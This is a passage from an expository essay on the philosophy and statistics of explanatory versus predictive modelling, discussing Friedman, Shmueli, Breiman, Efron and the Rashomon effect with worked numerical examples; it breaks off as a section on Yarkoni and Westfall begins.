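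In psychology, though, the candidate models are usually all false. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, asks what model selection is for when researchers know that every model is systematically wrong. She describes a related dispute between advocates of cross-validation, which has much the same aim as AIC, and advocates of Bayes factors, which BIC approximates. The two sides disagree about which prediction problem a researcher should try to solve.

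### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

Economists often assume that firms maximise their expected profits with full knowledge of costs and demand. Critics object that real managers don't make decisions this way. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that this doesn't matter, because the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. He meant predictions about the phenomena the theory is meant to explain, which don't include how managers reach their decisions.

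Friedman compares the firm to an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by assuming he knows the formulas for the best angles and calculates them instantly. He doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could get much the same result some other way. Similarly, leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each one had worked out where it would get the most sun.

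The best defence of Friedman's position is that every theory leaves things out, so no theory has fully realistic assumptions. The assumptions only have to be good enough approximations for the purpose. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same, so we can't tell from the pressure alone whether it is close enough to zero. We have to see where the formula predicts well, and Friedman counts a statement of those circumstances as part of the theory.

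Friedman also wanted economics to go beyond accurate forecasts and predict the consequences of any change in circumstances, such as a new minimum wage. The harm theory of tutoring would fail that standard as soon as the school ran a trial, however well the theory had forecast the scores of pupils who chose their own tutoring.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, that the goal is successful prediction, but he denies that this makes predictions the only relevant evidence. Picchio retells Hausman's analogy of buying a used car in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*. The buyer wants a car that will drive safely, economically and comfortably, but a road test isn't the only useful check. It covers a few miles on a few roads, and a look at the engine may show how the car will perform on others. A theory's past predictions are likewise only a sample of those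 that people will want from it, and its assumptions can give some idea of how it will do in new conditions.

Evidence about assumptions can also help decide between theories that make the same prediction. Friedman gives the example of a tax that raises the price of a product by exactly the amount of the tax. Competition among sellers could produce that result, and so could a monopoly, given suitable supply and demand. He concluded that the choice between theories that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, though simplicity and fruitfulness can guide it. But in this case an economist could start by counting the sellers, because the two theories assume different numbers of them.

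Picchio argues that Friedman broke his own rule in 1968, when he criticised the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. The curve still seemed to predict well, at least in the short run, but Friedman argued that it depended on workers failing to anticipate inflation, and that the trade-off would disappear once they came to expect it. A defender of Friedman could reply that this was also a prediction, and that the 1970s confirmed it, when inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. But Friedman arrived at it by asking whether the model's assumptions about workers were realistic.

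## Shmueli's argument that explanatory power is not predictive power

Friedman defended theories that predict well from false assumptions. Shmueli is concerned with the opposite case, researchers who have a causal theory, find that it fits their data and conclude that it will predict well. Her argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. Theories are about abstract constructs, such as trust or ability, while statistical models use measurements.
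2. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, so that the model represents the theory as accurately as possible.
3. A researcher who wants to predict tries to minimise squared bias and variance together.
4. A model with some bias can have so much less variance that its total error is smaller.

If Shmueli is right, the best model for explaining need not be the best one for predicting, even when both are built from the same data.

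### Theories and measurements

One of Shmueli's examples is a 2003 study of online shopping by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub. Part of their theory is that people are more likely to intend to buy from a website if they find it useful and easy to use. They gave a questionnaire to 400 students and got 213 usable responses. They measured usefulness by the students' answers on seven-point scales. The theory has no formula for how usefulness raises the intention to buy, so several statistical models could represent it.

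Gefen and colleagues use the answers as evidence about usefulness and intention. In *Predictive Analytics in Information Systems Research*, Shmueli and Koppius describe how a forecaster, who cares about the answers themselves, would redo the study. The forecaster would make each question a separate predictor, whatever construct it was meant to measure. They would also add anything else associated with buying, such as the number of previous purchases, and check whether people who skip questions are less likely to buy. Even a confounder can predict better than the proper causal variable if researchers can measure it more precisely.

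Shmueli presents the gap between constructs and measurements as the reason explaining and predicting differ. But her mathematical example below assumes a model that represents the theory correctly, and a false model still predicts better. The gap is therefore a second source of difference, and the bias–variance argument would work without it.

Shmueli groups the practical consequences under four headings:

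| | To explain | To predict |
|---|---|---|
| Causation and association | The model represents a causal relationship | An association is enough |
| Theory and data | Theory largely determines the form of the model | The researcher can learn the form from the data |
| Retrospective and prospective | The researcher tests existing hypotheses | The researcher forecasts new cases, using only what is known beforehand |
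| Bias and variance | The aim is low bias | The aim is a low sum of squared bias and variance |

The Netflix Prize illustrates the first two. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its rental customers' film ratings at least 10 per cent better than its own system. A team from AT&T, one of the eventual winners, found that information about actors and directors did not improve its best models, although the team thought this information explained some of what people like. Knowing which films a customer had chosen to rate did improve predictions, regardless of the ratings the customer gave.

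The third difference rules out some good explanations as forecasting tools. The price of oil today may explain airfares today, but someone forecasting next month's fares doesn't know next month's oil price, so they have to use an older price or forecast the oil price too.

Whether researchers want to explain or to predict can affect whom they should sample. For pupils grouped in schools, Afshartous and de Leeuw found in 2005 that adding pupils per school often improves prediction more than adding schools does, while adding schools is better for estimating the model's coefficients.

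### Which variables belong in a model of auction prices

Shmueli's longest example of an explanatory study is about eBay. Reiley, Bryan and colleagues (2007), in *Pennies from eBay*, analysed 461 auctions of collectible American one-cent coins. One of their models was:

log(price) = β0 + β1 log(book value) + β2 log(opening bid) + β3 (secret reserve price) + β4 (days) + β5 (positive ratings) + β6 (negative ratings) + error

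They found that a seller's ratings affect the price, and that negative ratings matter much more than positive ones. They call the analysis exploratory, but Shmueli points out that they state their conclusions in causal terms.

The model omits the number of bidders, which very probably affects the price. Reiley and colleagues left it out because it depends on the bidders' own choices. A low opening bid, for instance, may attract more bidders, who then push the price up. In that case the number of bidders would be a mediator, and holding it fixed would remove part of the opening bid's effect on the price.

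Someone forecasting the price before the auction opens also has to leave out the number of bidders, but only because nobody knows it yet. Once the auction is under way, the number of bidders so far becomes a useful predictor, and Shmueli reports that its growth over time and the path of the price are even more useful. A forecaster can use all of these without deciding which causes which.

Shmueli and Koppius later wrote that the number of bidders is useful for explaining the final price, which seems to contradict the reason for leaving it out. Its role depends on the theory. In a study of how competition affects prices, the number of bidders is the cause of interest, but in a study of the seller's choices, it is a consequence of those choices.

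Reiley and colleagues also worried that they had no good way to score how attractive each listing's photographs and description were. If sellers with bad ratings also take bad photographs, part of the apparent effect of the ratings may be due to the photographs. That would be a serious problem for a seller who wants to know what a bad rating costs, but not for a forecaster, as long as bad ratings and bad photographs continue to go together.

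### Where the error in a forecast comes from

The bias–variance difference rests on the decomposition of expected squared error given earlier, which takes only a few steps to derive. Call the true mean outcome for cases with predictor values x f(x), and call the prediction from a model fitted to one sample f̂(x). The average of that prediction over many samples is E f̂(x). For a new case with outcome Y, the error of the forecast splits into three parts:

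Y − f̂(x) = [Y − f(x)] + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)]

The first bracket is the random variation in the new case, the second is the model's bias (with its sign reversed), and the third is the error from having drawn this particular sample. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the three brackets and three cross products. The cross products average to zero because the first and third brackets average to zero by definition, the new case is independent of the old sample, and the bias is a fixed number. That leaves the three squares, whose averages are Var(Y), bias² and Var(f̂(x)).

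### Leaving out a true cause

Shmueli's appendix applies this to a regression in which two variables affect the outcome. It compares the true model with one that leaves out the second variable. The smaller model is biased, but it has one fewer coefficient to estimate, so its predictions vary less from sample to sample.

For the general case, Shmueli credits Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, a paper that summarises many earlier results. Leaving out q predictors gives better predictions when

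qσ² > β2′ X2′ (I − H1) X2 β2

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β2 contains the true coefficients of the omitted predictors, and X2 contains their values in the sample. H1 is the matrix that turns any variable into its best linear prediction from the predictors kept in the model, so (I − H1)X2 is the part of the omitted predictors that the kept ones cannot reproduce. Each estimated coefficient adds σ² to the variance of the predictions, summed over the sample. The left side is therefore the reduction in variance from omitting q predictors, and the right side is the squared bias that omitting them adds.

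Suppose that hours of tutoring (x1) and hours of homework (x2) both raise exam results, and that pupils who do a lot of one usually do a lot of the other:

score = β1x1 + β2x2 + noise

Both predictors are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The noise has variance 1, β2 is 0.3, and there is no intercept to estimate. The false model uses tutoring alone. Its average squared bias is only 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0171, because tutoring predicts most of the variation in homework. The table gives the average squared error, which is noise + squared bias + variance, for new pupils with the same hours of tutoring and homework as those in the sample.

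| | 20 pupils | 200 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| True model, tutoring and homework | 1 + 0 + 0.100 = 1.100 | 1 + 0 + 0.010 = 1.010 |
| False model, tutoring alone | 1 + 0.017 + 0.050 = 1.067 | 1 + 0.017 + 0.005 = 1.022 |

The false model predicts better with 20 pupils, but the true model predicts better with 200. The inequality reduces to 1 > 0.0171n, where n is the number of pupils, so the false model predicts better with up to 58 pupils. Its coefficient for tutoring is too high by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average, however many pupils there are, because it includes part of the effect of homework.

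The same inequality yields the conditions Shmueli lists. Leaving out a true cause improves prediction when the data are noisy, when the sample is small, or when the cause has a weak effect, varies little, or is highly correlated with the remaining predictors.

Shmueli also notes that dropping a predictor can improve forecasts even when its coefficient is statistically significant. In the sample of 20, the standard error of the homework coefficient is about 0.51. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the estimate would have to be at least about 1.1, more than three times the true value. A researcher who got such an exaggerated estimate would forecast better by leaving homework out of the model.

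Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, had already derived a similar rule. A true model with t parameters predicts better than a false one with m parameters if

Pt² − Pm² > (1 − Pt²)(t − m) / n

where Pt² and Pm² are the shares of the variation that the two models would account for in the whole population. The tutoring example again gives a threshold of 58 pupils. Shmueli quotes their conclusion that it is "not a valid inference" to take the model with higher predictive validity as the truer one. This denies inference C in its comparative form.

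### How much depends on the size of the sample

Once the sample is large enough, the true model predicts better than the false one, and adding more data doesn't reverse this. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who say that finding the true structure and predicting well may not differ significantly if the data are unlimited or free of noise. So the appendix supports a claim about finite samples. Showing that a false model can predict better even with unlimited data requires a different argument, for example one about confounders.

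Even in finite samples, the reversal may matter little. With 461 cases, as in the eBay study, and the other numbers as in the tutoring example, omitting a cause would improve prediction only if its coefficient were below about 0.11. With 20 pupils, the false model's error is 1.067 and the true model's is 1.100. The difference is only 3 per cent because most of the error is noise that neither model can predict. Shmueli and Koppius write that the best explanatory model will "almost always differ greatly" from the best predictive one, but an example with two variables cannot establish that claim about research in general.

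The example also raises a problem for the second premise. Suppose the researcher with 20 pupils wants to know the effect of tutoring and judges an estimate by how far it typically is from the truth. The true model's estimate is unbiased, but its typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is 0.51. The false model's estimate is 0.27 too high on average, but its typical error is 0.35. The false model is also closer on homework. It treats that effect as zero, which is an error of 0.3, while the true model's typical error is 0.51. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that simplified models sometimes give better parameter estimates as well as better predictions. In this example, the false model loses both advantages at the same sample size, just above 58 pupils.

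Whether the false model is the worse explanation with 20 pupils therefore depends on the standard used. It leaves out a real cause, so researchers can't use it to test whether homework matters. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of tutoring also contains the true effect in only about 79 per cent of samples. These are good reasons to avoid bias when testing a theory, which is what Shmueli means by explanatory modelling. But a researcher who wants the closest estimate of an effect must weigh bias against variance, as a forecaster does.

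### Fit, accuracy and R²

Much of Shmueli's evidence concerns a simpler mistake, treating fit to the sample as accuracy on new cases. Shmueli and Koppius searched the 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading journals of information systems, the study of how organisations and people use computing. They found 52 empirical papers that either had a predictive goal or claimed predictive power for an explanatory model. Only seven tested predictive power properly, by assessing out-of-sample accuracy with a suitable measure. The other 45 inferred it from measures such as R² or p-values. Of the 29 explanatory studies that claimed predictive power, only two had tested it.

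The count covers one field and ends in 2006. Shmueli also gives examples from ecology, economics and epidemiology. These show that the mistake occurs in other fields, but not how often, because she found them in what she describes as a cursory search.

The count also doesn't show how wrong the 45 papers were about accuracy. In the tutoring example with 20 pupils, the true model's average squared error is 0.90 on the pupils used to fit it and 1.10 on new ones. With 200 pupils, the figures are 0.99 and 1.01. So the R² of a simple regression on a few hundred people may be close to its predictive accuracy if the researcher chose the variables in advance and the new cases come from the same population. The risk of overstating accuracy is greater when researchers try many models and keep the best. Shmueli quotes the statistician Richard Berk, who says this makes even measures designed for prediction,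 such as AIC, too optimistic.

R² is also a poor measure of how well a model explains. Suppose that each hour of tutoring raises a pupil's score by exactly 1 point, and that all other influences are unrelated to tutoring and add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If hours of tutoring also have a standard deviation of 5, the regression has an R² of 0.5. In a school where hours of tutoring have a standard deviation of 1, R² is only 0.04, although the causal effect is the same and the model describes it correctly in both cases. With a single predictor, R² also stays the same when cause and effect are swapped, so a regression of flagpoles' heights on the lengths of their shadows has the same R² as one of shadow lengths on heights.

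Shmueli accepts that R² measures association, not causation, but says that in practice researchers rely on their theory to supply the causal interpretation. So "explanatory power does not imply predictive power" covers two claims. The first is that a model can fit its sample well and predict new cases badly, which is true because of overfitting and doesn't involve causation. The second is that a causally correct model can predict worse than an incorrect one, which the appendix supports. A critic of inference A needs the second claim, while the 45 papers are examples of people overlooking the first.

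### Two dimensions

Shmueli proposes treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two axes of a graph rather than opposite ends of one scale, with every model having some amount of each. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, remained useful for navigation long after astronomers had rejected its explanation of the heavens. Shmueli names string theory and Darwin's theory of evolution as explanations whose predictive accuracy nobody can test. Her choice of evolution is doubtful, since Douglas gives examples of what evolutionary theory predicts about fossils and genes.

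Researchers should decide in advance whether they aim to explain or to predict, and then report how well the model does both. Shmueli doesn't require an explanatory model to be the best predictor, but expects it to predict new cases with some accuracy. Accurate predictive models can also serve as a benchmark for how much of an outcome a theory might explain.

Shmueli also recommends comparing rival theories by the predictive power of their models. Shmueli and Koppius cite a study of software projects by Keil, Mann and Rai, who asked why managers keep spending on failing projects. Models based on four theories had similar explanatory power. All four were good at identifying the projects where managers had done this, but only two were also good at identifying those where they had not. Shmueli and Koppius say this difference was not easy to see from the models' coefficients and statistical significance.

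This advice is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where choosing the better predictor in a sample of 20 means choosing the false model. The false model predicts better there only because it has one fewer coefficient to estimate, so the comparison is safer when samples are large or the models have about the same number of parameters. Even then, a theory that wrongly treats a correlate as a cause may predict better.

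Shmueli has since extended the distinction without changing its substance. In a later set of slides, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?*, she gives more weight to description as a third goal and holds that explanatory, predictive and descriptive power cannot be inferred from one another. She also criticises the opposite habit in industry and machine learning of building a predictive model and then using it to explain. The abstract of a talk by Shmueli (2025) repeats the 2010 thesis almost word for word.

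The slides add a fifth difference, that explanatory models concern the average unit in a population and predictive models concern individuals. In the tutoring example, this difference accounts for more of the gap than the bias–variance trade-off does. When the true model is fitted to 200 pupils, its average squared error is 0.010 for the mean score of pupils with given hours of tutoring and 1.010 for an individual pupil's score.

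*Shedding Light on the Black Box* (2025) agrees that explanatory models in organisational research typically predict poorly when the data are large and varied, and proposes to integrate explanation and prediction through explainable machine learning. Such methods can show which inputs a model relied on, but those inputs may predict the outcome without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Scholz and Bürkner's simulations more directly challenge the claim that one power cannot be inferred from the other. When the models shared a sound set of variables, better prediction usually went with a better causal estimate. Shmueli's appendix compares models with different variables, so both results can be right.

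## Breiman's argument for judging models by predictive accuracy

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions. Nine years earlier, Breiman (2001) had argued in *Statistical Modeling* that they are closely connected, because a model that predicts new cases more accurately also gives more reliable information about nature.

The paper's subtitle, "The Two Cultures", refers to what Breiman calls the data modelling and algorithmic cultures in statistics. In the data modelling culture, statisticians assume that a particular kind of equation, such as a linear regression, generated the data, then estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. In the algorithmic culture, statisticians treat the data-generating process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts the outcome accurately. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to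 the data modelling culture. He had left academia and worked as a consultant for thirteen years, on problems such as forecasting the next day's ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The ozone project failed because the equations gave too many false alarms.

Breiman argues that the conclusions researchers draw from a fitted model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly. He says that the usual tests of fit rarely reveal a bad imitation, and that accuracy on new cases is a better measure. Since algorithmic models are usually more accurate than data models, he concludes that they can also tell us more about nature.

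### Conclusions about the model

One of Breiman's examples is a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in academic salaries. A statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, such as papers published and teaching record. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5 per cent level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objects that they had not asked whether the data could answer the question, or whether a linear model could have generated the data. For example, if pay rises ever more steeply with publications and men have most of the longest publication lists, a straight line will underestimate those men's pay. The gender coefficient may then absorb the difference even if the university pays men and women with the same record equally.

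In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox called this picture of applied statistics partly a caricature. He wrote that good statisticians start from a scientific question and choose a model that expresses it, rather than applying standard models mechanically. Breiman replied that most people who analyse data rely on standard software packages, and that those who fit his picture outnumber those who don't by at least 100 to 1.

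Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objects to the idea that a model has to represent the real mechanism. His example is a 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, essays in favour of ratifying the American constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted how often each man used 165 selected words and treated the counts as draws from a standard probability distribution. This model does not describe how people write essays, but they also examined how correlations between words, errors in the data and simpler methods would affect the answer. They found decisive evidence for Madison in ten cases and strong evidence in the other two.

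So a false model can support a true conclusion if the conclusion still holds when researchers change the doubtful assumptions. This is compatible with Breiman's view, since he claimed only that conclusions from a model that imitates nature poorly may be wrong. Researchers can also try the word counts on essays whose author they know, which is the kind of test he recommends.

### What tests of fit miss

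Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven predictors and controlled how far the true relationship departed from linearity. Standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the linear model until the departure was extreme. He gives no figures for this simulation, but he cites supporting theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, which shows that a test for every kind of departure at once has little power to detect any particular one. Plots of the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's fitted values, can also miss a bad fit. William Cleveland, a pioneer of such plots, admitted in 1993 that they could not reveal a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions.

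Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, agree and add an example. The Kolmogorov test, which is meant to check whether numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, is good mainly at detecting when too many of them fall above 0.5 or too many fall below it. Even Cox, who rejected the main thrust of Breiman's paper, wrote that unfocused tests of a model's adequacy rarely help.

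### Accuracy on new cases

Breiman pictures nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. We can test how well a model imitates the box by giving both the same inputs and comparing their outputs. A test set or cross-validation prevents overfitting from making the model look better than it is.

Cox replied that scientists often want predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. One of his examples is how many fewer Americans would get cancer if doctors cut the use of X-rays by 10 per cent. A model could predict very well who gets cancer under present practice and still be wrong about this number. Breiman agreed, and said that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model from the available data and knowledge of the subject. This is a large concession, since every question about a causal effect is about what would happen if someone changed the conditions.

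Bradley Efron, another statistician who commented on the paper, wrote that the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causal factors. He added that prediction alone is enough only occasionally, as when the post office wants a machine to read handwritten addresses. Breiman answered that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith we can put in the variables it identifies as important, and that a model that predicts barely better than a simple baseline deserves little faith.

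This rule has exceptions in both directions. A model based on a randomised trial of tutoring predicts individual scores poorly, but we can still trust its estimate of tutoring's effect. In the salary study, an algorithm could predict everyone's pay almost perfectly without showing whether there is discrimination. If the university gives women unfairly low teaching evaluations and then bases pay on them, the evaluations mediate the effect of gender on pay, and an algorithm may predict pay accurately without using gender.

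Kass also objects that cross-validation measures accuracy on cases statistically equivalent to those used to fit the model. He calls the assumption of such equivalence "staggeringly strange" in most scientific settings. Scientists trust findings that other researchers confirm under somewhat different conditions, which in neuroscience might include different recording devices or even different species.

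Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. He used the activity of 6,033 genes to predict which of 102 men had prostate cancer, using a random forest, Breiman's algorithm for combining the votes of many decision trees. When he fitted the forest to a random half of the men and tested it on the rest, it misclassified 1 of 51. When he fitted it to the half with the lowest identification numbers, it misclassified 12 of the other 51. Efron suspects that the study enrolled the men in roughly that order and that its procedures changed slightly along the way. The 2 per cent error rate was a valid estimate for men mixed at random from the same study, but Efron would worry about recommending the forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

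### Whether algorithmic models are more accurate

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of questions about a case, such as whether a patient is over 60, and choosing the next question according to the answer. To grow a random forest, a researcher fits perhaps a hundred trees, each to a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. At each branch, the algorithm considers only a few predictors, which it picks at random. The forest's prediction is the one that gets the most votes from its trees. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, including these four:

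| Data set | Forest, % misclassified | Single tree, % misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Types of glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4 | 12.4 |

Both methods belong to the algorithmic culture, so these figures are not evidence that algorithms predict better than data models. A more relevant comparison used four data sets on which an earlier project had tested 18 methods, including linear discriminant analysis, a traditional statistical model. The forest came first on all four. Efron warned in 2001 that such contests tend to favour new methods, because researchers can easily choose examples that suit the new methods and put less effort into the old ones.

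Breiman also held that accuracy generally requires complexity. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported the opposite. His logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, used 27 characteristics of borrowers and predicted slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. The regression also beat the company's more traditional scoring model on data from one, two and three years later.

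Breiman thought that Hoadley's case was an exception. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that such cases are the norm when outcomes are noisy. When her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, no complex method improved on logistic regression. Complex neural networks do predict far better than simple models when the task is to recognise objects in photographs, but that task has little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. If Rudin is right, the complex models Breiman preferred are often unnecessary, but his reasons for judging models by their accuracy are unaffected.

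### Information from an accurate model

The main medical example in Breiman's paper uses data on 19 variables for 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4 per cent on patients not used to fit the model, and a random forest to 12.3 per cent.

The most important variables also differed between the two models. In the logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors. But a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To measure importance in the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients left out of the fitting and recorded how much the error rose. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 raised it most. A forest using either one alone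 had an error rate of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better because they are highly correlated.

Breiman concluded that the more accurate model gave better information. Efron was not sure what "important" meant. He pointed out that in an earlier analysis of many resamples of the data, variable 12 or 17 had appeared important in 60 per cent of them and variable 19 in 59 per cent. Breiman acknowledged that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition and that his own definition concerned prediction.

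That definition limits what a doctor can learn from the forest. In the public data file, variable 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and variable 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Both show how badly the liver is already failing. They help predict who will die, but this does not mean that draining the fluid or giving albumin would prevent the death.

Hoadley raised another problem, which he called the "Ping-Pong theorem". If Breiman beat the company's best model with a forest, the company could add more variables and beat the forest, and so on. Hoadley inferred that if a variable is important in an accurate model, there is always an equally accurate model without it. He offered no proof, but Efron later produced an example with the prostate data.

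The forest that misclassified 1 of 51 men had used 348 of the 6,033 genes. Efron removed the most important gene, fitted a new forest and got no errors. A forest fitted without the top five genes made 3 errors, and one without the top 160 made 2. When he removed all 348, the new forest used 364 other genes and made no errors. He then removed those too, for a total of 712, and the next forest made 1 error. Many genes are weakly associated with prostate cancer, and many different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. A gene's importance in one forest is therefore poor evidence that the disease depends on that particular gene.

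Efron offers two mathematical reasons why predicting is easier than finding out which variables matter, which he calls attribution. First, a rough estimate can predict almost as well as a good one. Given 25 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the median's squared error as an estimate of the true mean is 57 per cent larger than the sample average's. For predicting the next draw, its squared error is only 2 per cent larger (1.063 against 1.040), because nearly all the error comes from the new draw. Second, a forest can add up many weak signals, whereas attribution requires finding each one separately. Efron considers an idealised study in which most genes are irrelevant and the rest all have the same effect. If the number of irrelevant genes rises a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many relevant genes, while attribution requires about a hundred times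 as many.

Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, argues that both of Breiman's cultures only describe data, and that neither gives researchers a way to learn about causes or choose policies. He proposes using a causal model to choose which variables to adjust for, and then an algorithm to make the predictions. In the made-up school, the causal model would show that pupils' starting level is a confounder. An algorithm could then predict each pupil's score with and without tutoring, and the average difference would be the correct effect of 5 points.

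Pearl thinks researchers can safely leave the predictions to algorithms that nobody can interpret. Bradic and Zhu tested a version of this on simulated data, using random forests to predict both the outcome and who received a treatment. The forests had data on every confounder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the treatment's average effect should have contained the true value in 95 per cent of simulations. With 6,000 cases, they did so in 94 per cent of simulations when there were 2 covariates, but in only 32.5 per cent when there were 20. In a separate simulation with 200 covariates, the figure fell from 18.5 per cent with 1,000 cases to 0.1 per cent with 6,000, as the estimates became more precise around the wrong value. Bradic and Zhu could not say why. Their simulations cover only two artificial situations, but they show that having the right variables does not guarantee a reliable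 estimate.

Rudin prefers to avoid fitting a model of the outcome. Her group's methods compare cases that are almost identical except for the supposed cause, such as tutored and untutored pupils with the same starting level. Researchers can then inspect the matched cases. But matching still requires data on the confounders, and matching pupils on their starting level won't correct for a difference in motivation that nobody recorded.

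### Many models with the same accuracy

In the film *Rashomon*, four people witness the same incident and give very different accounts of it in court. Breiman uses the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are 142,506 sets of five to choose from. Breiman imagines that these three equations all have errors within 1 per cent of each other:

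y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

Only x₈ appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. A researcher who fitted only the equation with x₁₂ might report that x₁₂ has a large influence on y, unaware that other equations fit just as well without it. Breiman uses this to criticize data modellers, who often fit one model, find that it passes the usual tests and take its coefficients as a description of nature.

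The same example counts against using accuracy to find the right mechanism. Breiman notes that many equations will also be within 1 per cent of each other when the researcher measures error on a test set. Algorithms have the same problem. He once fitted a small neural network 100 times to the same data from different random starting values, and found 32 different solutions with about equal test error. Researchers can use accuracy to rule out models that predict badly, but not to identify the right one among those that predict well. Breiman suggests averaging many models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. But an average of the three equations would use all fourteen of their variables, whether or not any of them causes y.

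More data can sometimes show which equation is better. If the errors are normally distributed, lowering the sum of squared errors by 1 per cent raises the log-likelihood by about n/2 × log 1.01, where n is the number of cases. With 100 cases the gain is a negligible 0.5. With 2,000 cases it is about 10, which makes the data roughly 20,000 times more probable under the better equation. But more school records would not help to choose between the harm and selection theories of tutoring, because both make the same forecasts.

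Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman's claim that accurate models must be complex. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so a noisy problem usually has many models that are almost equally accurate. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so some of these models are likely to be simple. Rudin counts decision trees that fit on a sheet of paper as simple, as well as linear equations. Her argument explains why a simple model often predicts as well as any other, but it gives no reason to think that the simple model describes the real mechanism.

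Researchers now study sets of equally accurate models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the error of a satisfactory reference model. The right tolerance depends on the application. Rudin reports that computers can now list every good small decision tree for a data set, although *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a complete list is generally infeasible.

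Much of this work concerns the people the models make predictions about. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) describes a similar problem in forecasting, where equally accurate models can predict different paths over time.

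For explanation, it is more useful to ask whether a variable matters in every good model. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) calculate the range of a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, then widen it to allow for variables that nobody measured. The researcher has to set a limit on how much predictive information the missing variables could hold, and the result is only as trustworthy as that limit. In data on loan defaults, the percentage of a borrower's credit accounts that carried a balance seemed important when it was the only variable, but once the models used other variables too, the range of its importance included zero.

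Another variable, the external risk estimate, remained important throughout. It summarizes other signs that a borrower may default, so it works rather like a barometer reading. It can improve the forecast in every good model, but changing the number in a borrower's file would not in itself make the borrower more likely to repay.

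## Yarkoni and Westfall's case for putting prediction first in psychology

Breiman wrote mainly for statisticians. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) applied his distinction to psychology, where they think most researchers pursue explanation without seriously considering prediction. In their view, this has left the field with many theories that describe mental mechanisms in intricate detail but have little or no known ability to predict what people will do.

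Yarkoni and Westfall argue that psychologists usually judge a model by how well it fits the sample, or by whether its coefficients are significant and have the signs that a theory implies. Neither shows how accurate the model will be for other people. Fit overstates that accuracy because of overfitting, and researchers overstate it further when they try several analyses and report the best one. Yarkoni and Westfall conclude that many accepted explanations would fail on new data. They recommend methods from machine learning to prevent this, and they expect a greater emphasis on prediction to produce better explanations in the long run.

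### Fit to the sample and accuracy on new people

Psychologists often put the word "predicts" in the titles of their papers, as in "impulsivity predicts problem gambling". Usually they mean only that the two go together in their sample. But a researcher who claims to predict 50 per cent of the variation in people's education from their personality and background implies that the same equation would do about as well with other people from the same population. Yarkoni and Westfall simulated one case in which that is roughly true and one in which it is badly wrong:

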